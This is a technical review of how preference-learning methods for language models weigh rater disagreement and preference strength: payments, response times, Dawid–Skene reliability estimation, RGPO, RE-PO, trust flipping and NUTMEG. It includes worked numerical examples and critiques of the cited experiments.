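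Only one rater labelled each pair in the training data, so the data can't show how much two people would pay for the same improvement. On a small separate set, the raters agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum paid them bonuses for agreeing, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

The quality checks are weak. Whitfill and Slocum's random example of a high payment is a label of 6.34 for a full answer about data structures over one that consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so the label may reflect a corrupted file. They also report that a model trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on votes, but only the first model was trained to predict payments.

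Finally, they argue that the distribution of payments contradicts the Bradley–Terry model because it has thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model only makes an assumption about the noise when people judge one pair, so it doesn't restrict how strength of preference varies from one pair to the next.

### Do payments lead to better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model they preferred overall. Labellers also gave a vote and a payment for each prompt. Training adjusted a single number, the weight on the first model, and Whitfill and Slocum counted a loss as correct if it put more weight on the model the labeller preferred overall. Across 401 cases, squared error on payments was correct 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO on votes.

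The two losses chose different models in only 48 cases. The loss based on payments chose correctly in 44 of them, and the loss based on votes in 16. These add up to more than 48 because a choice between equally good models counted as correct for both losses, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, the payment loss chose the better model 32 times and the vote loss 4 times.

That is a large advantage where the losses differ, but it may be exaggerated because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising. The right answer in each case was a single labeller's overall preference, so the test doesn't measure how well payments resolve disagreements between people.

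In a second test, a reward model supplied the labels for full training runs on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Training on its exact score differences led to 50% higher average reward than training on its votes. Real payments are much noisier than that. The third test used the same procedure with CardinalPrefs:

| Measure | Votes (DPO) | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a new pair as the rater did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
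| The same, with pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs where the better answer has better substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs where the better answer has better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

These results fit the theory. Training on payments barely changed how many pairs the model ranked correctly, but the model did better where raters would pay more and worse on style. But the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. On Arena-Hard, both models lost to GPT-4 at least 94% of the time.

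The results also depend heavily on β, the constant in DPO, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the model trained on payments ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and the model trained on votes 50.0%. At 0.25, both ranked 34.0% correctly, far worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum describe the advantage of payments as robust because payments never did worse, but changing β affected accuracy more than switching from votes to payments did.

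### Whose dollars count

The theory concerns the preference of one person, the developer, and Whitfill and Slocum state that they are not trying to combine different people's preferences. Averaging the five labellers' payments reduces the error if they are all imperfect guides to what the developer wants. But if the labellers want different things, the proof gives no reason to think the average is the best compromise.

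Whitfill and Slocum put the labellers on a common scale by dividing each person's payments by that person's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's values by a positive constant leaves that person's preferences unchanged. But when a developer adds up several people's values, multiplying each person's values by a different constant can change which option wins.

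Suppose each of the panel's four unsure raters made payments with a standard deviation of $2 across all the pairs they judged. Their $1 payments for A then count as 0.5 each, or 2 in total. If the fifth rater's standard deviation is also $2, their $10 payment for B counts as 5, and B wins. If their standard deviation is $10, the same payment counts as 1, and A wins. The fifth rater feels the same about this pair in both cases, and only their payments for other pairs differ.

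Dividing each rater's payments by the spread of those payments corrects a distortion if the rater names large amounts out of habit or because they are rich. But it removes a real difference if the rater names large amounts because the answers matter more to them, perhaps because they take the drug in question. It can also remove a real difference when raters judge different kinds of prompt. If a pharmacist judges only drug doses and a colleague judges only poems, both sets of payments end up with the same spread, so a typical dosing error counts no more than a typical clumsy rhyme.

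Rescaling protects against some exaggeration, since a rater who doubles every payment gains nothing. But exaggerating only once can still help a rater, because one enormous payment among 5,000 labels could count for about 70 standard deviations. Some rescaling was unavoidable in CardinalPrefs, since the amounts were hypothetical and not all in dollars. Because of the rescaling, though, the experiments don't test the main attraction of money, which is that $5 from one person might be comparable to $5 from another.

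### Why speed might reveal strength

Response times cost nothing to collect, and raters don't have to put a number on their feelings. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard explanation called the drift-diffusion model. A rater accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better answer at a rate r equal to the difference in value. The rater chooses once the evidence reaches a threshold, a in favour of one answer or −a in favour of the other. The model predicts

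P(A preferred) = σ(2ar)

average time = a × tanh(ar) / r

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 2ar. The second shows how response times provide information that votes lose when a preference is strong. If nearly everyone chooses A, it may take thousands of votes to tell a large difference from a very large one, but the average response time keeps falling as r grows. For simple reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when using votes alone, but much more slowly when response times are included.

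The threshold a represents caution, which varies between raters. For example, suppose two raters both value A over B by r = 0.5. The first has a threshold of 1, chooses A 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. The second has a threshold of 2, chooses A 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units. Their preferences are equally strong, but the second rater's would look stronger if measured by votes and weaker if measured by speed.

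Sawarni and colleagues treat the threshold as known and assume that all raters share one reward function. If the threshold is unknown, their method recovers only r/a, which would make the cautious rater's preference look half as strong as the other's. Reading speed and fatigue also affect response times, so *ResponseRank* uses only the order of the times and compares times only within the same rater.

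### How ResponseRank turns times into a loss

The method groups comparisons by rater, and the developer can subdivide the groups, for example by text length. Within each group, the method lists the chosen answer first in every comparison and sorts the comparisons from shortest response time to longest. It then adds an artificial item, the anchor, at the bottom of the list with a fixed score of zero.

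The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the top item from the whole list, then of the next item from those that remain. The chance of choosing an item is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the remaining scores. Here the items are comparisons, and the score of each is its margin in favour of the answer that the rater chose. For a fast comparison with margin m₁ and a slow one with margin m₂, the probability of the ranking is

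e^m₁ / (e^m₁ + e^m₂ + 1) × e^m₂ / (e^m₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor's term, since e⁰ = 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It favours positive margins, where the reward model agrees with the rater's choices, because the anchor comes last. It also favours a larger margin for the fast comparison than for the slow one, because the fast one comes first. With a single comparison in the group, only the second fraction remains, and the loss is ordinary log loss.

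Suppose each panel member's judgement of this pair is ranked with one other comparison by the same rater. At the start of training, when both margins are zero, the faster comparison in each ranking has a pull of 2/3 and the slower one a pull of 1/6. If the four unsure raters were slower on this pair than on their other one, their combined pull towards A is 4 × 1/6 = 2/3. If the fifth rater was faster on this pair, that rater's pull towards B is also 2/3, so the opposing pulls cancel.

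The tie ends as the reward model learns the raters' other comparisons. If the margin reaches 2 on the four raters' faster comparisons and 0.5 on the fifth rater's slower one, the pull on the disputed pair becomes 0.39 from each of the four and 0.73 from the fifth. A then wins, because the fifth rater's fast choice counts for less than two of the others' slow choices.

Longer rankings separate strong and weak preferences more sharply. In a ranking of five comparisons whose margins are all zero, the fastest has a pull of 0.83 and the slowest a pull of −0.45, so training at first moves the model away from the rater's choice in the slowest comparison. That comparison's pull becomes positive once the other margins have grown enough.

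### Results with simulated raters

The researchers first tested the method on simulated raters, with only 50 training comparisons per run and 100 runs per setting. They divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the response times in each group by a random factor to imitate fast and slow raters. The table shows how often each method predicted the better item in new pairs.

| How the simulation produced choices and times | Log loss, no times | ResponseRank | One ranking pool for all groups | Shuffled times |
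|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data, depending on the setting, to match the accuracy that log loss reached with all of it. The gain was smallest under the drift-diffusion model, where response times are noisiest. Comparing response times between groups gave worse results than ignoring them. However, the simulations assumed that all raters choose faster when their preferences are stronger, which needs support from real data.

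### Results with real preference labels

The test on MultiPref gave little support to that assumption. The researchers drew one of the four labels for each pair at random, to imitate ordinary preference data, and trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then averaged the scores from 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Source of the ranking | RewardBench 2 |
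|---|---|
| None (log loss) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the pair's four raters | 55.6% |
| Strength that the rater stated | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than log loss. The recorded times were a poor measure of how long raters took to choose, because they also included time spent on other judgements and written justifications. Within each rater's labels, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement among raters. A dataset that timed only the choice might give better results. The gain from stated strength was small enough to be due to chance.

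Agreement raised the score by three points and let ResponseRank match log loss with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four labels per pair, so the smaller dataset required nearly three times as many labels. The extra labels don't fully explain the gain, because using the same agreement scores as soft labels under log loss added only half a point, which could be due to chance.

To measure agreement, *ResponseRank* counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the total for one answer from the total for the other, and divides by the number of raters. The panel's graded version gives

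(4 × 0.5 − 1) / 5 = 0.2

Five slight preferences for A would give a score of 0.5. The fifth rater's strong objection therefore moves the pair down the ranking and keeps its margin small, which is a reasonable way to treat a dispute. Which response wins still depends on whose label the developer happened to draw, so the objection doesn't make B more likely to win. The agreement score records the size of the majority, not its direction. If three raters clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, drawing the last rater's label trains the reward model to strongly prefer B. The researchers tried putting such labels at the bottom of the ranking instead, but this made little difference, partly because most randomly drawn labels agree with the majority.

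The control tasks tested whether better reward models lead to better behaviour, using reinforcement learning to train three simulated robots and a car merging onto a motorway. No human raters took part, so the strength of each preference was the true difference in reward between two clips. Without raters to group by, the method ranked random sets of 16 comparisons. The table shows the final reward over five runs, with 95% margins of error.

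| Task | Log loss | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Merging car | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

ResponseRank had the higher average in three of the four tasks, but the ranges overlap in all four. Five runs are too few to show a reliable benefit, even with perfect information about preference strength.

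### When two people's preferences count as equally strong

Ranking each rater's choices separately avoids comparing a slow reader's response times with a fast reader's. But the rankings all train one reward model, and the method gives every rater's strongest preference the same weight, even though a rater who cares intensely about every answer can produce the same ranking as one who barely cares about any. Dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation has a similar effect, but it preserves the relative sizes of that rater's payments.

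| Method | Two raters' preferences count as equally strong if | Difference that it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in dollars | They would pay the same amount | How much a dollar is worth to each |
| Payments relative to a reference improvement | They value it at the same multiple of the reference | How much each cares about the reference |
| Payments divided by the standard deviation | They pay the same multiple of their own typical variation | How much each cares overall |
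| ResponseRank, grouped by rater | They hold the same place in similar rankings | How much each cares overall, and the gaps between places |
| Drift-diffusion model with one threshold | They take the same time on average | How cautious each is |

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give each type of rater a separate reward function. A small transformer infers a new rater's reward function from a few of their past choices. From choices alone, its predictions stay wrong for some raters no matter how many choices it sees. Adding response times corrects this. Sun and colleagues call the task impossible without response times, but their proof covers only a transformer with a single, simplified layer. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover the reward function without response times, given enough of the new rater's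 choices.

The correction also assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, so a cautious rater would again seem to care less. Even if every threshold were known, the drift-diffusion model would measure each rater's preferences in units of that rater's own noise, as averaging log-odds does.

Giving every rater the same overall influence resembles a majority vote, except that raters can use more of their influence on the pairs they care about most. This is hard to defend when one group has more at stake on every pair. If patients and casual users both rate a medical assistant, methods that equalize raters would count the patients' strongest preferences no more than those of the casual users. A developer who wants the patients to count for more has to give them a larger weight, and cannot work out how large it should be from their rescaled payments or the order of their response times.

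## Estimating which raters are reliable

When a question has a right answer, a developer can weight raters by how often they have been right. The panel's fifth rater then counts for more if their past judgements were accurate, whatever grade or confidence they report on this pair. Few preference datasets include correct answers, so most methods estimate accuracy from how raters agree and disagree with one another.

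### Weights for known accuracies

Suppose the panel is judging the drug doses. Past checks show that the four raters who chose A are each right 60% of the time, and that the fifth, who chose B, is right 90% of the time. If the raters make mistakes independently, and neither answer was more likely to be right beforehand, the odds on B are

(0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)⁴ = 9/5.06 = 1.78

so B is right with a probability of 64%. If the fifth rater's accuracy were 80%, the odds would be 4/5.06, B's probability would fall to 44%, and A would win.

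This is the earlier rule of adding log-odds, but it uses each rater's record instead of their stated confidence. A vote from a rater with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for each of the four and 2.20 for the fifth. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions. The fifth rater outweighs the other four combined, so the rule always follows the fifth and is right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a majority vote among the same five people. If every rater were only 60% accurate, a majority vote would need about 40 of them to reach 90%.

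The rule is harder to apply when the developer has to estimate the raters' accuracies. A rater who got all ten test questions right would receive an infinite weight. For raters with short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. This gives the four raters weights of 0.1 each and the fifth a weight of 0.4, so the four together exactly tie with the fifth. These weights equal the pulls of soft labels under log loss when the reward difference is zero, and both have an upper limit of 0.5.

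### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. The user's guide to Stan, a statistics program, describes their application as coding what doctors reported about patients' histories, and notes that the same model suits diagnostic tests. For pairs of answers, the method works as follows:

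1. Guess which answer is right for every pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's error rates, meaning how often they choose B when A is right and A when B is right.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that A is right for each pair, as in the drug example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

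Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximization, or EM. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". To see how slow it is, suppose our five raters, with true accuracies of 60% and 90%, judge a very large number of pairs, and the method starts from majority votes. The last column shows the probability of B on pairs where only the fifth rater chose B.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of each of the four | Estimated accuracy of the fifth | Probability of B |
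|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 79.1% | 11% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 77.7% | 21% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 79.4% | 33% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 82.2% | 41% |
| Eventually | 60% | 90% | 64% |

The first round overestimates how reliable the four raters are, because it scores them against a majority that they helped form. B takes more than 20 rounds to overtake A, so a developer who stops before then gets the majority's answer on these pairs.

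The method can find the better rater because accurate people agree with others more often. If two raters with accuracies a and b make mistakes independently, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and a little algebra gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Any two of the four agree on 52% of pairs, which implies an accuracy of 60% each. The fifth agrees with each of them on 58%, which then implies 90%. (Accuracies of 40% and 10% would fit equally well, with everyone usually wrong. Starting from the majority vote steers the method away from that solution.)

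This reasoning fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the four raters all prefer longer answers and therefore agree with one another on 70% of pairs, while the fifth still agrees with each of them on 58%. The same calculation now gives an estimated accuracy of 82% for each of the four and 63% for the fifth, however often the longer answer is wrong.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

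Huang and colleagues, who counted MultiPref's confidence labels, apply Dawid–Skene to preference data in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They first reduce every judgement to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. This step gives "slightly better" and "much better" the same label, so it discards how strongly the fifth rater objected.

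Each rater then has nine probabilities, one for every combination of true preference and reported label. For example, a rater who is reluctant to pick a winner will often report a tie when one response is better. After the estimation, each pair has a probability for each of the three possible true preferences, and RGPO keeps the most probable one. If that is a tie, RGPO drops the pair from training.

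A rater's reliability score is the average of three probabilities: that they report correctly when response A is better, when response B is better, and when the two are tied. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score gives these cases equal weight, so a rater who always identifies the better response but never calls a tie scores only 0.67, slightly above MultiPref's average of 0.646.

RGPO also gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how far its raters agree. Leave out anyone who called a tie, and let P be the share of the total reliability score that belongs to raters who chose A. The entropy

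H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

is 0 if everyone chose the same response and 1 if the two sides are equal. Agreement is s = 1 − H, and the weight is

½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, and λ is a constant. At the default λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.881 and a fully contested pair has 0.5, which is 57% as much. Lowering λ brings the ratio closer to 50% but never below it, so a contested pair always keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one.

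In the drug panel example, with reliability scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the inferred preference is B if ties are ignored, by the 64% calculation above. The four raters who chose A hold 2.4 of the 3.3 points of reliability, so P is 73% and the weight is 0.577, or 65% of a unanimous pair's. RGPO therefore trains the language model to prefer B, using a weight that measures how much the raters agree. The weight would be the same if the inferred preference were A and reliability were divided the same way.

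The weight multiplies DPO's log loss on a hard label. This reduces a disputed pair's effect on training, but the loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of B grows. With the inferred 64% as a soft label instead, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.58, and training would not push the margin beyond that.

### What improved, and why

Huang and colleagues trained the language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The baseline used each pair's majority label. They tested the models on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers with GPT-4's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The table gives win rates for DPO.

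| Data | Model | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref | Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref | Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref | Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
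| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

They repeated the comparison with SimPO and IPO, two variants of DPO. RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score in all 12 combinations of data, model and training method, and the Arena-Hard score in ten. But some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%. Training Qwen on HelpSteer2 lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score under all three methods, with or without RGPO.

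Further tests with Llama and DPO on MultiPref separate the two parts of the method and compare it with filtering by stated confidence:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Majority labels, unsure judgements removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weight only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both parts of RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

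Most of the gain comes from the inferred preferences. The agreement weight helps only in combination with them, and its exact form matters. Using s itself as the weight, which removes fully contested pairs, gave 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, no better than majority labels. Of the values of λ that Huang and colleagues tried, λ = 3 gave the best score, 39.1%. At that value, a contested pair keeps 76% of a unanimous pair's weight. But the scores rise and fall irregularly as λ changes, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

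Inferring preferences also changes which pairs remain. Under majority voting, 12.3% of MultiPref's pairs are ties, and under RGPO 29.0% are. On HelpSteer2 the share rises from 11.7% to 31.9%. Since ties drop out, RGPO trains on 7,424 MultiPref pairs where the baseline uses 9,177, a cut of 19%. (Training time per epoch also fell by about 19%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to cleaner supervision, but having fewer pairs explains it.)

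The improvement could therefore come from favoring reliable raters' labels, or simply from leaving out doubtful pairs. A run that dropped the same pairs but kept the majority's label on the rest would distinguish these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one. RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, where it can't have learned which raters were reliable because the dataset doesn't identify them. This gives some reason to suspect that the improvement comes from leaving out doubtful pairs.

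The comparison with filtering by stated confidence is also weak evidence of how well such a filter would work on data where raters used the whole confidence scale. MultiPref's raters so rarely called themselves unsure that the filter removed only 4% of the judgements, yet it achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard.

### Confidence from a small language model

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a small language model's confidence instead of people's. They train the small model on human labels for 30% of the pairs and use it to label the rest. A larger model then trains on those labels, each weighted by 2p − 1, where p is the probability the small model gives its preferred response. A label with p = 60% gets a weight of 0.2, and one with p = 99% gets 0.98.

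For a single label, this weight produces a pull of p − 0.5 when the margin is zero, the same as a soft label p. But as with RGPO's weight, the margin can keep growing, so the label's confidence affects only how fast it grows.

Weighting worked better than filtering. Averaged over six combinations of model and data, it scored 72.3%, against 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30% of the labels. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the one it gave before preference training. The weighted method also scored higher than training on all the human labels, averaging 68.8% against 66.4% for one family of models and 70.6% against 65.1% for another.

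These labels beat human ones even though the small models agreed with the human labels on only 63–69% of pairs. This may be because a small model learns the common pattern in people's choices and leaves out their individual mistakes. But the scores are also measured against different baselines. Before preference training, Afzali and colleagues trained each larger model to imitate the preferred responses, chosen either by people or by the small model. A model that started from better responses had less room to improve. Each result comes from a single run.

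The small model's confidence measures how predictable a choice is, not how reliable a rater is or how much raters agree. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on MultiPref were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. If small models behave the same way, weighting by confidence will do little to reduce the influence of disputed pairs. The method also gives dissenting raters less chance to affect the result, because the larger model receives no human label for 70% of the pairs.

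### Learning reliability during training

*RE-PO* estimates each rater's reliability while the language model trains, and it needs only one label per pair. The model's own current prediction takes the place of other raters' votes. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability p and the rater's reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

and training uses w as a soft label. At the start, when p is one half, w equals η. Suppose the model later gives only a 5% probability to a choice by a rater with a reliability of 90%. Then w is 32%, and the pull towards the rater's choice is w − p = 0.27, where plain log loss on a hard label would pull with 0.95.

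For any rater with a reliability above one half, w is greater than p, so the label still moves the model towards the rater's choice, though less and less strongly as the model gives that choice a lower probability. The paper overstates this effect when it describes labels with a low w as reversing the direction of training.

With known reliabilities of 60% and 90%, this loss gives the panel an exact tie, with a margin of zero, while Dawid–Skene gives B 64%. The results differ because *RE-PO* fits each label separately, as if each rater had faced a fresh draw from the Bradley–Terry model, while Dawid–Skene assumes that all five raters saw the same pair, with one right answer. Under that assumption, several votes support one another more strongly.

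On MultiPref, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. The benefit depends on the initial reliability setting. In another test, with Mistral and a dataset that doesn't identify its raters, the method beat DPO by 7.0 points when initial reliability was set to 90%, but by only 2.4 points at 99% and 2.6 at 75%.

### Reversing a rater

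A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the developer knows to believe the opposite. The log-odds weight takes care of this automatically, since an accuracy of 10% has a weight of −2.20. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build the same idea into the reward model. They give each rater a trust value α, and the chance that the rater prefers A becomes

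σ(αm)

When a rater's trust value α is near 1, their choices count as usual. When α is near 0, their choices have almost no effect, and when it is near −1, a vote for response B raises the score of response A. Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together, so a rater's α rises when their choices agree with the model's current scores.

This creates a problem, because changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same. The reward model could learn the exact opposite of what people want and conclude that the reliable raters are the perverse ones. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone and all margins at zero, which makes the first update an ordinary majority vote. They tested the method on simulated raters, with 200 runs for each mixture:

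| Raters | Runs that learned the right reward |
|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% |

Starting from large random margins instead lowered the success rates in the first two cases to 18% and 36%. In tests of every possible mixture of ten raters, the method found the right reward about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

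In one simulated task, a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. With one reversed rater among four, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that treated all raters as equally reliable stayed near zero. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed, the full method scored about 950 and a version based on Dawid–Skene's error rates scored about 850. A reversed rater could even be useful. When one replaced a random rater in a group of two reliable and three random raters, the score after 500 comparisons rose from 263 to 533.

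No people took part in these experiments, and it isn't obvious who the reversed raters would be in practice. Someone might misread the scale and tick the wrong end every time. It seems less plausible that someone would recognise the correct drug dose and reliably pick the other one. But some raters may consistently like what most others dislike, and their labels would look the same. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a dissenter's labels could override valid preferences where people legitimately hold different values.

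### Raters with minority values

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreement that comes from error, but recording disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience. Measuring a rater's reliability by agreement with other raters can't separate these two kinds of disagreement.

Suppose most raters share one set of values, a minority shares another, and every rater applies their own values correctly 90% of the time. If the inferred answer follows the majority's values, a minority rater will match it only 10% of the time on pairs where the two sets of values conflict. The minority rater's apparent accuracy depends on how common such pairs are.

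| Pairs on which the values conflict | Minority rater's apparent accuracy | Weight of their vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | −0.85 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

If a minority rater's values conflict with the majority's on half the pairs, the method gives that rater zero weight, the same as someone who clicks at random. This weight applies to every pair, so the method ignores the rater's votes even on drug doses or spelling, where both groups want the same thing and the rater is usually right. If the values conflict on more than half the pairs, the method counts each of the rater's votes as a vote for the other response.

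Huang and colleagues reply that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and not a claim about the correct answer. This is a reasonable defence where little depends on the result. In one of their examples, four raters split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm, and RGPO chose the first. Neither choice wrongs anybody, and any reward model has to score both lists somehow.

This doesn't answer the objection, though, because the calculation is the same whatever we call its result. A summary of a divided group should reflect how divided the group is. If all five panel members have an accuracy of 90% and split four to one for A, Dawid–Skene gives A odds of 9⁴ to 9, or a probability of 99.9%. That is right if the question is about a drug dose, but if it is about a poem, the split suggests that roughly 80% of people prefer A, and near-certainty misrepresents their preferences.

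RGPO's other steps soften this only a little. With five equally reliable raters, the agreement weight for a four-to-one split is 72% of a unanimous pair's, and all of it supports A. Dropping inferred ties removes some disputes from training, but the model must still score similar responses later, based on what it learned from pairs with clearer majorities. The objection also applies to much of the data, because most disputes in MultiPref probably lack the single right answer that the method is meant to find. Factual or other errors contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref disputes in Zhang and colleagues' hand-checked sample.

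In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested the objection with simulated raters. The simulation had 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels and five judgements each. The two groups' true opinions differed on a varying share of the items. Raters also answered at random some of the time, up to 25% on average. Dawid–Skene, majority voting and three related methods recovered the majority's opinions accurately throughout, but missed more of the minority's opinions as the groups disagreed on more items.

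NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group of raters, so it lowers a rater's estimated reliability only when they disagree with their own group. It recovered most of the minority's opinions with little loss of accuracy on the majority's. Its estimates of individual raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their actual competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes each item has one true label for everyone.

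The simulation suits NUTMEG because the artificial raters follow its assumptions exactly. Each belongs to a known group, and all members of a group agree unless they answer at random. Real groups are less uniform, and a developer may not know which characteristics to group raters by. NUTMEG's estimated labels were also less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data on the minority. With five judgements per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items have no minority rater, so the method has to estimate the minority's opinion from other items.

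Separate labels for each group make the disagreement clearer but don't resolve it. When NUTMEG's labels show that one group prefers A and the other prefers B, a reward model with a single score per answer still has to rank one answer higher.

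## The sign estimator and raters with strong preferences

Aouad and colleagues want a reward model to rank answers by average utility, which is how much raters value an answer on average. They show that log loss on hard labels fails to do this because it gives the surest raters the least weight. Their replacement, the sign estimator, ranks answers correctly if raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, but it can fail when a minority has far more at stake than everyone else.

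### How log loss discounts strong preferences

Suppose each answer has a list of features, such as accuracy and brevity, and each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of them. Let x be the list of feature differences between answers A and B, and b the rater's list of weights. The rater votes for A with probability σ(b·x), where b·x is the sum of each difference times its weight. In this model, a rater with strong preferences is also confident, voting the same way on a given pair almost every time.

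The reward model has the same form but only one list of weights, c, for everybody. Log loss on the pooled votes is lowest when

E[x σ(c·x)] = E[x σ(b·x)]

where E is the average over all pairs and raters. If the feature differences follow a standard normal distribution, a result called Stein's lemma turns each side into a multiple of the weights themselves:

c × E[σ′(c·x)] = E[b × σ′(b·x)]

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. At a probability p, it equals p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a yes-or-no choice with probability p of yes. Log loss therefore recovers an average of the raters' preferences, weighted by the variance of each rater's votes. On a single pair, that variance is 0.25 for a rater who is guessing and 0.0099 for one who is 99% sure.

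The table shows how this affects raters with preferences of different strengths. Strength here is the typical size of the difference in value between two answers, and a rater's influence is strength multiplied by variance.

| Strength | Average variance of votes | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |

Stronger preferences have more influence, but that influence levels off at about 0.40. A rater who cares ten times as much as another should count ten times as much towards average utility, but counts 1.9 times as much under log loss. The exact formula assumes linear utilities and normally distributed features. The cause is more general, because a rater who goes from 99% to 99.99% sure casts almost the same votes.

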